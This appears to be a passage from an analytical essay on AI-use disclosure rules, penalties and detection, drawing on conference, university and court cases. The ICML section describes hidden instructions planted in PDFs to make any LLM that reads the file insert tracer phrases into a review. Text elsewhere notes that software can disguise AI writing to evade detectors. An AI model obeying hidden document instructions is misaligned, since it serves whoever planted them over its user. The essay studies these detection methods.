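The closest test for AI is a field experiment by Almog (2026), *Barriers to AI Adoption*, with 450 freelancers on the online job market Upwork. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred images into categories. After each first answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. A human-resources specialist then scored each worker, and a better score raised the chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

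Workers whose AI use was private switched in 30.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent for workers whose AI use was visible. Workers whose use was visible were also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1, and they spent longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. Almog therefore measured how much accuracy workers lose by avoiding AI needlessly, in a setting where they couldn't hide their use and could only reduce it. The experiment shows that people care who sees their AI use, but not whether they would be more honest on a confidential form.

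Showing the declaration only to the firm's quality checker could greatly reduce the F + R needed to make honesty the better choice. Suppose that 7 of the 10 days the analyst loses by declaring come from her manager's lower opinion of her and 3 from the trouble of an extra check. If only the quality checker sees her declaration, she loses 3 days. If she conceals her AI use and the firm discovers it, she still loses the full 10, because a disciplinary case will reach her manager. Declaring is now better for her when 3 < 0.05 × (10 + F + R), so F + R only has to exceed 50. If there is a one in five chance that the manager hears of the declaration anyway, F + R has to exceed 78, which is still far below 190.

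Confidentiality suits a rule meant for counting AI use or tracing later faults. It works less well when the evaluator needs the information, as kernel maintainers do when they decide how closely to read a patch. An institution with enough staff can have one person read the declaration and check the risky parts while another judges the result, but a small software project usually can't. And if a client is paying for human analysis, hiding the declaration from the client defeats the purpose of the rule. Confidentiality is easier for journals, because authors already send declarations to an editor, who can withhold them until the reviewers have made their recommendations. Showing reviewers the answers in the submission form, as Mohapatra and Pruthi advise, would probably raise D.

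Keeping the declaration confidential until the journal has accepted the paper may also help with important work, because it would remove at least the risk to acceptance. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that authors have most reason to under-report AI use in the work that matters most to their careers, since the disclosure is permanent and the stigma is immediate. Honest people can drift into under-reporting. They may forget a chatbot's part in the early thinking because they later rewrote every sentence, or compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever ChatGPT suggests. Loi offers reasoning rather than evidence, but the argument implies that D is highest for the work where readers most want disclosure.

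### Asking everyone, and having leaders go first

Asking everyone whether they used AI spares people from having to volunteer it, but that alone won't protect them, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. A large number of honest answers could protect them. If only two of ten analysts declare AI use, their manager may rank those two last, but if all ten declare it and the manager marks them down equally, the ranking stays the same.

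D therefore depends on what other people do. Suppose it is 10 days when nobody else declares and falls steadily to 2 when everybody does. With q at 0.05 and F + R at 100, declaring is the better choice only when D is below about 5.3, which requires roughly 59 percent of staff to declare. Below that share, those who declare have a reason to stop, while above it the others have a reason to start. A firm could therefore run the rule for years with almost no declarations, even though widespread declaration would also be stable under the same penalties. The firm would do better to start everyone on the same day than to phase the rule in team by team, unless managers compare people only within teams.

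Leaders who declare first could help get past that point by making AI use look normal, which Schilke and Reimann think would soften the penalty. The leaders would probably lose standing themselves, judging by the results for Zimmer and for the warehouse director, who was himself a leader disclosing AI use to his staff. Those experiments measured the leader's own standing, not whether others found it easier to disclose afterwards. A director can limit the damage by starting with a routine technical task, such as a budget spreadsheet, and not using AI for dismissal letters. It probably also matters that the leader declares on the same form as everyone else, because a speech in favour of AI doesn't show staff what happens to someone who declares using it.

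### Promising that declared use won't count

The most direct remedy is to promise in writing that declared AI use alone can't count against the work. Deno makes this kind of promise to its contributors. Errors would still count, so an editor could reject a paper for invented citations but not for disclosing that a chatbot drafted the introduction.

Almog's experiment gives reason to doubt that a promise is enough. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to score them only on their likely accuracy in another round of the same AI-assisted task. They still used the AI less when the specialist could see how they used it. Telling one group that the specialist also knew about their strong records on Upwork made no difference. When Almog let workers choose a compliment for their public feedback, those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use were more than twice as likely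 to ask for one about confidence in their own judgement. They seem to have feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

The workers' fear of being judged for using AI was reasonable. Some of those who came back for the second job rated other workers' profiles. These raters earned more if they ended up with an accurate partner, but they still marked people down for using AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

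In Almog's model, such a penalty distorts decisions. If the AI is 85 percent likely to be right, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own. If each switch carries a penalty a third as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, she should switch only when she is less than about 52 percent sure. Between 52 and 85 percent, she keeps her own answer even though she knows the AI's is more likely to be right.

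A promise therefore needs a procedure to support it. The evaluator could record a score before opening the declaration and give a written reason for any later change. To check whether evaluators keep the promise, the institution could also give each declared report to two managers and show the declaration to only one, chosen at random. The average difference between their scores is the part of D that comes from evaluation. With about 75 reports scored each way, an institution would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the warehouse experiment, and it could then show its staff the result.

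## Setting the penalty for concealment

An institution can rarely remove every disadvantage of honestly disclosing AI use, so it also needs a penalty for hiding it. It has to decide how severe the penalty is, what triggers it, how it varies from case to case and who bears it.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

The honesty condition can also be written as a ratio. If q is the chance that concealed AI use is detected, getting caught must cost more than 1/q times as much as declaring. Suppose two consulting firms each detect a fifth of concealed use, so getting caught must cost more than five times as much. At the first firm, an analyst loses 2 days' pay by declaring and 22 if the firm catches her hiding AI use. That is 11 times as much, so she declares. At the second firm, declaring triggers a formal review that costs analysts 100 days' pay, and getting caught costs 300. The second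 firm's penalty is far harsher, but its analysts are better off hiding their AI use because getting caught costs only three times as much as declaring.

A general crackdown on AI can make this worse. If the second firm adds another 100 days' pay to the cost of both declaring and getting caught, getting caught will cost only twice as much.

### What triggers the penalty

An institution can punish people for using AI, for not declaring it, or for harm that results, such as an invented reference in a paper. Punishing AI use amounts to a ban, so it also punishes people who declare their use. Punishing people for not declaring it gives them a direct reason to declare, but the institution then has to prove AI use that the person may deny.

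Harm is usually easier to prove than concealment. An editor can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, whatever the author says about their AI use. But if authors get the same penalty for an invented reference whether or not they disclosed using AI, they have a reason to check their references but no reason to disclose.

A penalty for invented references can discourage disclosure if editors check declared papers more closely. Suppose 4 percent of authors who use AI submit an invented reference, and a rejection costs an author 100 days' pay. An editor catches half of these errors in papers that declare AI use, but only a tenth in other papers. An author who uses AI then expects to lose 2 days' pay if he declares it and 0.4 if he doesn't. The editor can remove this difference by checking everyone's references equally carefully.

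### How ICLR enforced its rule

For its 2026 meeting, ICLR had one of the stricter disclosure rules in academic publishing. Authors had to state any LLM use in both the paper and the submission form. ICLR treated a violation as a breach of its Code of Ethics and could desk-reject the paper, which means rejecting it without completing its review.

After people complained about machine-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed LLM use. It planned to use AI detectors only to choose papers for closer checking, since detectors can be wrong. It would act only if an area chair, who oversees reviews for a group of papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

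In practice, therefore, ICLR mostly punished harm. Its software extracted the references from submissions and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then programme chairs checked the flagged references, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

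ICLR treated reviewers similarly. It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs were to treat this as one sign of a poor review. ICLR didn't want to penalise reviewers who made sound judgements but used an LLM for the wording, even though its rules also required them to disclose that use.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4 percent. That figure covers every kind of violation, and the conference says only that invented references partly explain why it was higher than in earlier years. It still gives an upper limit on how many concealers lost their papers. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64 percent of the submissions, so about 7,000 had none. If half of those involved AI use, and if all 779 rejections were for hiding it, ICLR caught 22 percent of the concealers. The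 true share is almost certainly much lower.

An author who used an LLM carefully and said nothing was therefore fairly safe, while one who declared LLM use but left in an invented reference had the paper rejected. ICLR had good reason to enforce the rule this way, because it could defend each rejection with evidence that anyone could check. But the rejections gave authors little reason to disclose. If the threat of sanctions did contribute to the high disclosure rate, it was probably because authors didn't yet know how ICLR would enforce the rule, as they do now.

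### Certainty and severity

In the simplest economic model of punishment, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. The honesty condition allows the same trade-off. Criminologists have found that people don't behave quite like this. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed research on policing and prison sentences and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does. Lengthening already long sentences seems to deter few people. Nagin stresses that the certainty that matters is the chance of getting caught.

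Certain punishment doesn't always deter people either. A programme in Hawaii called HOPE jailed people on probation briefly and almost immediately for every violation, and in a randomised trial they were less than half as likely as others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. When researchers repeated the experiment in four other places, they found no overall reduction in arrests. This research concerns crime, and a professor deciding whether to mention ChatGPT may think about risk more carefully than someone deciding whether to steal a car. The research is still a reason not to rely on a rare and drastic penalty.

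Severe penalties can also reduce the chance of punishment, because the people who impose them become more cautious. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) models this effect. Suppose a firm's disciplinary panel issues a written warning, equivalent to losing 20 days' pay, when it has fairly good evidence, which it gets in one case out of five. For dismissal, equivalent to losing 200 days' pay, the panel wants near-certain proof, which it gets in one case out of a hundred. Replacing the warning with dismissal makes the penalty ten times as heavy but halves the expected penalty, from 4 days' pay to 2.

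ICLR's penalty for invented references seems about right by this standard. Having a paper rejected hurts, especially for a student who needs publications, but the authors can correct it and submit it elsewhere a few months later. The chairs could therefore impose the penalty routinely and allow appeals for mistakes.

### Grading the penalty

If every omission gets the same penalty, an author who forgot to mention a grammar check is treated like one who had a chatbot write the paper. Editors will be reluctant to enforce such a rule, and an author who has already left out something minor faces no extra penalty for hiding more serious use.

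John Palfrey, a visiting law professor, gives examples of how cases differ. Palfrey (2026), in *Academic Writing and AI*, thinks that asking an LLM to comment on an idea is like asking a colleague over lunch, though some disclosure could make sense. Having it write a whole law review article from three notes and submitting the result without saying so is, he writes, a big problem. A journal that agreed might use a scale like this:

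| What the author did | What the journal does |
|---|---|
| Left out a minor, permitted use | Adds the missing line |
| Left out a use the form specifically asked about | Issues a warning and corrects the record |
| Denied it when an editor asked, and the editor proved it | Rejects or retracts the paper |
| Included invented references or data | Rejects or retracts the paper, whether or not the author declared AI use |

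The large increase in penalty between the second and third rows gives an author a reason to tell the truth when an editor asks. Suppose admitting the use costs 20 days' pay, and the editor can prove a false denial 30 percent of the time. Counting only formal penalties, a proven denial must then cost more than about 67 days' pay for the author to admit the use. If admitting it costs only 5 days' pay, a penalty of 17 for a proven denial is enough. But admitting the use when asked must still carry some penalty, or authors will leave it off the form and wait to see whether anyone asks.

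### Who bears it

A desk rejection penalizes every author on the paper, including those who didn't know a colleague had used a chatbot. ICLR went further and said it could reject the papers of anyone who posted a very poor review with false claims or invented references. Those papers may have co-authors who had nothing to do with the review.

One argument for penalizing all co-authors is that they can ask each other about AI use far more easily than an editor can find out, and they have more reason to ask if they could all lose the paper. Palfrey argues that a scholar remains responsible even when a research assistant used AI without telling him, because he should have supervised the assistant better. That seems fair for invented references, which the scholar could have checked, but less fair for undeclared editing that he had no way of noticing.

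Shared penalties also give a co-author who learns of concealed AI use after submission a reason to keep quiet, since the whole group would lose its paper if they spoke up. A journal can avoid this by letting any author correct the disclosure without penalty until the reviews come back. After that, it could penalize silence only among the authors who knew.

### The resignation of Dartmouth's provost

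The most prominent penalty for undeclared AI use so far was mostly informal. Santiago Schnell was provost of Dartmouth College, its chief academic officer, when the news outlet Semafor ran newspapers' guest columns through an AI detector in August 2026. The detector classified his *Washington Post* column on AI cheating as entirely machine-written. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reports his reply that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments". The student newspaper's detector then found high rates of AI text in his other recent writing and none in work from before ChatGPT. In The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), he said that AI was no substitute for his own judgement or authorship. The newspaper's detector classified that statement as AI-written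 too, and Schnell said he had drafted it himself and used AI for the language.

Palmer (2026) reported in *Dartmouth Provost’s ‘AI Dependency’ Sparks Backlash* that some students and faculty members called for the college to fire him and complained of a double standard. On September 25 the college's president, Sian Beilock, appointed a committee of five, including a former provost. The committee used no AI detectors and relied partly on logs of Schnell's conversations with Claude, which he had used through the college's account.

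The committee concluded in Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) that Schnell had broken publishers' rules at least twice, in the *Post* column and in a chemistry article published on September 16. After the journal's reviewers asked for major revisions to the article, he had Claude edit the manuscript substantially, fix code and generate figures. The journal required disclosure of such use, but he disclosed nothing when he submitted the article or when it appeared.

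Schnell told Beilock that he had relied on old author instructions and that the updated ones covered only substantive edits. He said he hadn't made any, but that "a disclosure would have been the best approach". He also said the requirement dated from 2025, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On October 6, with the inquiry under way, he told the journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code review and consistency checks, but he didn't mention Claude. The committee concluded that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use" and had fallen short of three college policies, including its code of ethical conduct.

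The committee acknowledges the limits of its report. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth in July 2025, and the committee had less than four weeks, so it concentrated on pieces for which it could find a publisher's rule, records of AI use and a missing or incomplete disclosure. The findings therefore can't show how much of his writing broke a rule. Schnell handed over his college laptop but not the logs from his personal AI accounts, and the committee says he didn't make himself available to meet when asked or suggest other times. The committee wasn't following the college's disciplinary procedures and recommended no discipline.

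Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) announced on October 28 that Schnell had resigned and was leaving the university, and Beilock wrote that "this was his decision". Palfrey reports that Schnell denied the allegations and said he hadn't had an adequate opportunity to respond. That conflicts with the committee's account, but both accounts could be partly right, since a few weeks is a short time to answer for more than a year of writing.

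Hendershott (2026) argues in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* that Schnell was a scapegoat. She compares his use of AI to the help she got from a copy editor on her latest book, and says his critics cared only that he had used AI, not what he used it for. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the public reaction, since the detectors couldn't tell editing from authorship, but it doesn't fit the committee's report very well. The committee described what Claude did, which went beyond copy-editing, and based its conclusions on publishers' rules and Schnell's candour. She is right that nothing in the report suggests AI supplied his scientific findings.

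### What others may learn from the case

The committee proposed no sanction, so nearly all of Schnell's losses were exposure loss, which an institution can't control. A journal that only wants to correct a paper's disclosure should consider that the correction may end a prominent author's career.

The case should encourage people to disclose AI use in work they haven't submitted yet. One line about Claude in the chemistry article would have done Schnell very little harm compared with concealment. But readers may also notice that the committee used chat logs from the college's own system, a point highlighted in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026). The logs from Schnell's personal accounts stayed private, which gives anyone who wants to hide AI use another reason to switch to a personal account. An obscure author may also decide that journalists would never bother to investigate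 him.

The case probably has the worst effect on people who have already published work with undeclared AI use. Suppose a professor with several such papers thinks coming forward would cost him 150 days' pay and getting caught would cost 200, with a 5 percent chance of getting caught. He then compares a certain loss of 150 days' pay with an expected loss of 10. Making an example of someone raises the penalty he expects if he is caught, but it also raises the penalty he expects for coming forward unless the institution makes clear that it treats people who come forward differently. Schnell's email to the journal doesn't show how Dartmouth would have treated someone who came forward, because he sent it after the inquiry had begun and didn't mention Claude.

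### Whether candour helps in court

Judges have dealt with many more cases than universities have, and they usually explain their penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first case of its kind to attract wide attention, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They kept pretending the decisions were real for weeks after the other side questioned them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean early. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

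Lawyers who admitted their mistakes have had mixed results. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing didn't exist. The judge gave the lawyers credit for withdrawing the filing and paying the other side's costs, but he still fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case. He also fined two others who had signed it without checking $1,000 each. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), three lawyers from a large firm admitted the problem and apologised. The judge disqualified them from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't effective deterrents.

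So judges say that candour matters, but a lawyer who has just discovered an invented case in her own brief couldn't easily predict how much admitting it would help. Comparing the fines doesn't show how much, because the cases differ in much more than candour and judges have lost patience over time. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database lists well over a thousand such rulings, but it misses many of the lawyers who correct a brief before anyone complains, since their cases often produce no ruling. In all four cases here, the lawyers admitted the problem only after someone else had raised it.

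A journal or employer can be clearer than the courts by publishing the reduction in advance. For instance, it could say that anyone who answers the first inquiry fully and truthfully will get a warning at most, unless the work contains fabricated material.

### When to call it misconduct

The publisher Frontiers argues in *AI in research* (2026) that the research community should stop treating every AI-related problem as misconduct, because AI use is now normal and the limits of acceptable use are still unclear. A finding of misconduct implies that someone meant to deceive or was badly careless, but many people who leave out a disclosure have only missed or misread the rule. Misconduct cases also take months and can follow a researcher for life, so editors will start very few, and most undeclared use will have no consequence.

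A common objection to mild penalties is that people ignore them. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* said much the same about fines, and most Linux kernel contributors who used AI apparently left out the disclosure tag. But the kernel project never enforced its rule, so we can't learn much from it about how people would respond to a small penalty they expected to receive. Lawyers are a better example, because they kept citing invented cases even though their opponents had every reason to look up the citations. Many of those lawyers apparently didn't know the cases were invented, though, so a heavier penalty would work only by making them check their citations.

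On balance, it seems better not to treat a first failure to disclose a permitted use as misconduct. Correcting the record and issuing a warning take little enough effort to do every time. Misconduct proceedings are better kept for people who fabricate material, lie when an editor asks them directly, or keep leaving out disclosures after a warning, when they can't plausibly say they didn't know the rule.

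## Making detection likely and false accusations rare

A well-judged penalty does little if people expect to get away with hiding their AI use. An institution can raise the detection probability q, but doing so carelessly also raises the false accusation rate. It can detect undeclared use through text detectors, marks hidden in documents, records of the work, random audits, questions to the author and reports from colleagues. Some of these methods can provide much stronger evidence than others, and some work less well once people know about them.

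### How many flags are wrong

If 200 of 1,000 texts contain undeclared AI writing and a detector catches 80 percent of those 200, it correctly flags 160 texts. The number of wrong flags depends on its false positive rate for the other 800.

| False accusation rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 160 | about 2 | 1% |
| 1% | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 5% | 160 | 40 | 20% |

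At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a fifth of the people flagged are innocent, even though the detector's maker could truthfully advertise that it correctly identifies 95 percent of human writing.

The share of flags that are wrong also rises as people become more honest. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts contained undeclared AI writing, the detector with the 5 percent rate would flag 16 of them and 49 innocent texts, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong. An institution therefore needs a more accurate detector as more people follow its rule.

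Even a low error rate can also produce many false accusations. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, note that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. A false accusation rate of 0.1 percent could mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and 3 percent could mean 2,250.

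### How accurate detectors are now

Saha and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on peer reviews from 2013 to 2017, on similar reviews after an LLM had polished the language, and on reviews that an LLM had written from scratch.

| Type of review | Labelled "AI" by Pangram | Labelled "AI" by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0% | 1% |
| Human-written, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
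| LLM-written | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The old reviews may have been in the detectors' training data, which would make the top row look too good. Other tests give similar results, though. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including GPT-5.3. With no errors in 200 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. It was weaker on AI text in languages other than English, catching about 71 percent.

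Most of these figures are for text written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, but a lot of real AI use falls in between. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of research abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent, both far more than the 3 percent in the table. The difference probably depends partly on what counts as a flag, because both products have a "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when mixed labels and less confident results counted as AI use. An institution should decide which labels count before seeing any results.

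A detector can establish that a text closely resembles AI writing, but not whether the rule exempted the use in question or whether the ideas were the author's own. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism checkers, can't cite evidence for their conclusions. An accused author gets a label and a score, with no evidence to check or rebut.

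Detectors may also become less effective as people learn to expect them, although the evidence on how much is contradictory. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram still labelled about 93 percent of AI-written reviews as AI or mixed after software had reworked them to disguise their origin. However, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that more than 96 percent of disguised abstracts got past both detectors.

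### Writers whom detectors misjudge

In a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students, one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the essays as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The best products have improved since then, but many detectors are still unreliable on non-native writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Six flagged more than 88 percent of the manuscripts, and four flagged less than 1 percent.

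Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram or GPTZero. One detector they tested, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 25 percent of their manuscripts on its standard settings. When Saha and colleagues set its threshold using old peer reviews, it flagged only 0.2 percent of human-written reviews. So an institution can't assume that the error rate on a detector's website holds for its own writers. It can measure the rate by running the detector on work from before ChatGPT, as the cancer journals did, but it should measure the rate for non-native writers separately.

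False flags are more likely in short texts. The detection company Turnitin has reported that its tool falsely flags non-native writers significantly more often than native writers only when a text has fewer than 300 words. People who write in their own language and translate with AI face an additional problem, because a machine did produce the English sentences. The evidence that detectors falsely flag autistic writers is so far anecdotal.

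An average error rate also doesn't show who is wrongly flagged. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a detector which relies on features of style will repeatedly flag a person whose natural writing has those features. A rate of 0.2 percent might mean that everyone has a small chance of being wrongly flagged, or that one person in 500 is flagged on almost everything they write. For the same reason, a second flag on the same author is weak confirmation of the first, and two detectors may agree only because both misread the same style.

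### MIT's advice against relying on detectors

In August 2026 an MIT committee recommended against relying on AI detectors in teaching. It expected students to respond with ever better tools for disguising AI text, leading to an arms race that would take both sides great effort and benefit nobody. It also worried that detectors would wrongly flag non-native English speakers and neurodivergent students, and that policing would damage trust between students and teachers. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't consider a detector's output sufficient evidence on its own. A Boise State University committee went further in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education*, advising against using detector output as evidence of misconduct at all.

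The MIT report calls detection software "quite unreliable", which seems too harsh for the best products on wholly machine-written text, where the report itself accepts that some tools are reasonably accurate. Its advice still makes sense for a university, because students often use AI for only an outline or a single section, and a teacher can talk to them. A conference that has to check tens of thousands of reviews in a few weeks is in a harder position.

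### ICML's hidden marks

ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, offered reviewers two policies in 2026. The strict policy banned LLMs. The permissive one let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that in surveys of past reviewers, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy. They also acknowledge that allowing polishing would make some detection tools unusable, since a flag would no longer imply a violation.

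ICML then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any LLM that processed the file to include two particular phrases in the review. A human reader wouldn't normally see it. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, using the method that Rao and colleagues had developed. Because the draw doesn't depend on the reviewer, nobody's natural style makes a match more likely.

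This works only if the phrases rarely appear by chance. In one of Rao and colleagues' simpler versions, the LLM begins the review with one of 1,200 possible openings. With that version, as many as 44 of the roughly 53,000 reviews under ICML's strict policy could have matched by coincidence. ICML used pairs of phrases instead, and its organisers put the chance of even one false match among all those reviews at 0.0001.

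*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reported that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers broke the strict policy, about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under it. Someone checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

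ICML also rejected 497 papers. Each submission must have one author nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers had served in that role, so their own submissions were at stake. (The announcement first linked the papers to all 506, and the organisers corrected it on March 26.) The reviewers had agreed not to use an LLM and had used one, and the organisers stressed that they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

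These marks give much better proof than a detector, but they missed most violations. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed ICML reviewers anonymously in July, excluding those who had been caught. Of 732 respondents under the strict policy, 165 (22.5 percent) said they had used an LLM anyway. If that share holds for all the reviewers under the strict policy, about 2,400 broke the rule without being caught, and ICML caught roughly one violator in six. If q is one sixth, the losses from getting caught must total more than five times D for honesty to be the better choice.

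Hidden marks also work less well once people know about them. People knew about ICML's for almost the entire review period, and the organisers said the marks might catch only the most careless users. Some survey respondents called the method "already obsolete". NeurIPS nevertheless used hidden prompts later in 2026, and reviewers soon noticed and discussed them online, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer at first rejected a paper because he wrongly thought its authors had planted the prompt to cheat.

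One of the phrases NeurIPS treated as a sign of AI use was "The claims of the paper", which many people might write without AI. ICML's very low error figure depended on rare phrases drawn separately for each paper. Another institution can't claim the same figure just because it also hides prompts in its documents.

The method works only when the institution supplies a document that people might give to a chatbot. It therefore suits peer review and class assignments, but is little use to a journal checking authors or a firm checking consultants, who start from their own material. A missing mark also doesn't prove that a person did the work, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) acknowledges about its classroom version.

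### Why reviewers broke a promise they had agreed to make

ICML's organisers said they assigned the strict policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they were happy with either. ICML's rules also hid a reviewer's preference from authors and other reviewers, so asking for the permissive policy carried little stigma. This may seem to show that people will hide AI use even when they lose nothing by being honest.

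However, some reviewers had to give something up to choose the permissive policy. Authors could insist that only reviewers under the strict policy read their paper, but authors who did this and also reviewed had to accept the strict policy themselves. Someone who wanted human readers for their own work and an LLM's help reviewing other people's therefore had a reason to agree to the strict policy and then break it.

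The permissive policy also banned uses that many reviewers seem to have wanted. In the survey, 36.5 percent of those working under it admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as having an LLM draft part of the review. A reviewer who planned to paste in an LLM's verdict would have broken either policy, so the permissive one gave them no honest way to do it.

Many others probably meant it when they agreed. Respondents who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed workload, time pressure and uncertainty about the limits, which came after they had agreed. Some people's agreement was also weaker than others'. In a sample from Kim and colleagues, Pangram classified 59 percent of reviews by people who had preferred the strict policy as human-written, compared with 47 percent for people who had accepted either policy and were assigned the strict one.

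The ban had some effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the willing reviewers to the strict or the permissive policy, and Pangram classified 48 percent of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 35 percent under the permissive one. The policy made almost no difference to papers' scores or to which papers ICML accepted.

So offering a permissive option doesn't remove the need for detection. But ICML's experience is weaker evidence about disclosure than it might seem, because ICML asked people to promise in advance what they would do, while a disclosure rule asks them at submission what they did. A reviewer who ran out of time and used an LLM could still answer truthfully, provided the answer didn't get their own paper rejected. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe how they used an LLM, in a culture that doesn't stigmatise the answers.

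### The NeurIPS position-paper track

NeurIPS relied on a text detector for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results. Authors had to write the papers substantially themselves, use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and state how they had used it. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) announced it would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, and request evidence of human work for another 123. The June newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) repeated both figures.

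The chairs had Pangram divide each paper into passages and used the share flagged as AI-written as the paper's score. With the standard passages of 250 to 350 words, 28 percent of papers scored 100 percent, compared with only 2 percent when the passages were about 100 words. The chairs used the shorter passages, which gave authors more benefit of the doubt.

| Score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
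|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejection without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Rejection without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or didn't declare any | Rejection without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors supply evidence | 123 |

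There are decent reasons to think most of these papers broke the rule. When the chairs tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference, none reached 50 percent. They also tried various uses of AI on ten older passages, and Pangram flagged none of the clearly permitted uses, though ten passages is a very small test. Saha and colleagues add that even if Pangram wrongly flags 3 percent of polished passages, a merely polished paper should very rarely reach 50 percent. In a paper with 50 passages, that would take 25 wrong flags where we would expect one or two. But this assumes the errors are independent. If an author's style causes one wrong flag, it may cause them throughout the paper.

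The third row of the table is the most relevant to designing disclosure rules. Authors who scored 60 percent kept their papers if they had declared AI use and lost them if they had not. Declaring AI use therefore gave some protection, which few disclosure rules offer. But an author who truthfully wrote "no AI" and whose style the detector misread faced the lowest threshold and could not appeal, while an author who admitted using AI and scored 85 percent could at least present evidence. Authors in the third row should have been allowed to respond too, because they had only 22 papers and accusing someone of a false denial is serious.

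### Drafts, version histories and logs

NeurIPS asked the 123 papers' authors for an online version history that showed the paper before and after the AI edits. The authors had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes. MIT's committee also suggests that students work on platforms that save successive versions, partly because a version history can show that someone finished hours of work in minutes.

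Records of the writing process can show how the work developed, which a detector can't. They also help innocent people, who otherwise have no way to prove that they didn't use a chatbot. Logs from an AI tool can show even more, as Dartmouth's committee found when it read the provost's conversations with Claude. But all these records can be incomplete, because someone may have drafted on paper or in a program that saves only the latest version, and an employer can't see personal AI accounts.

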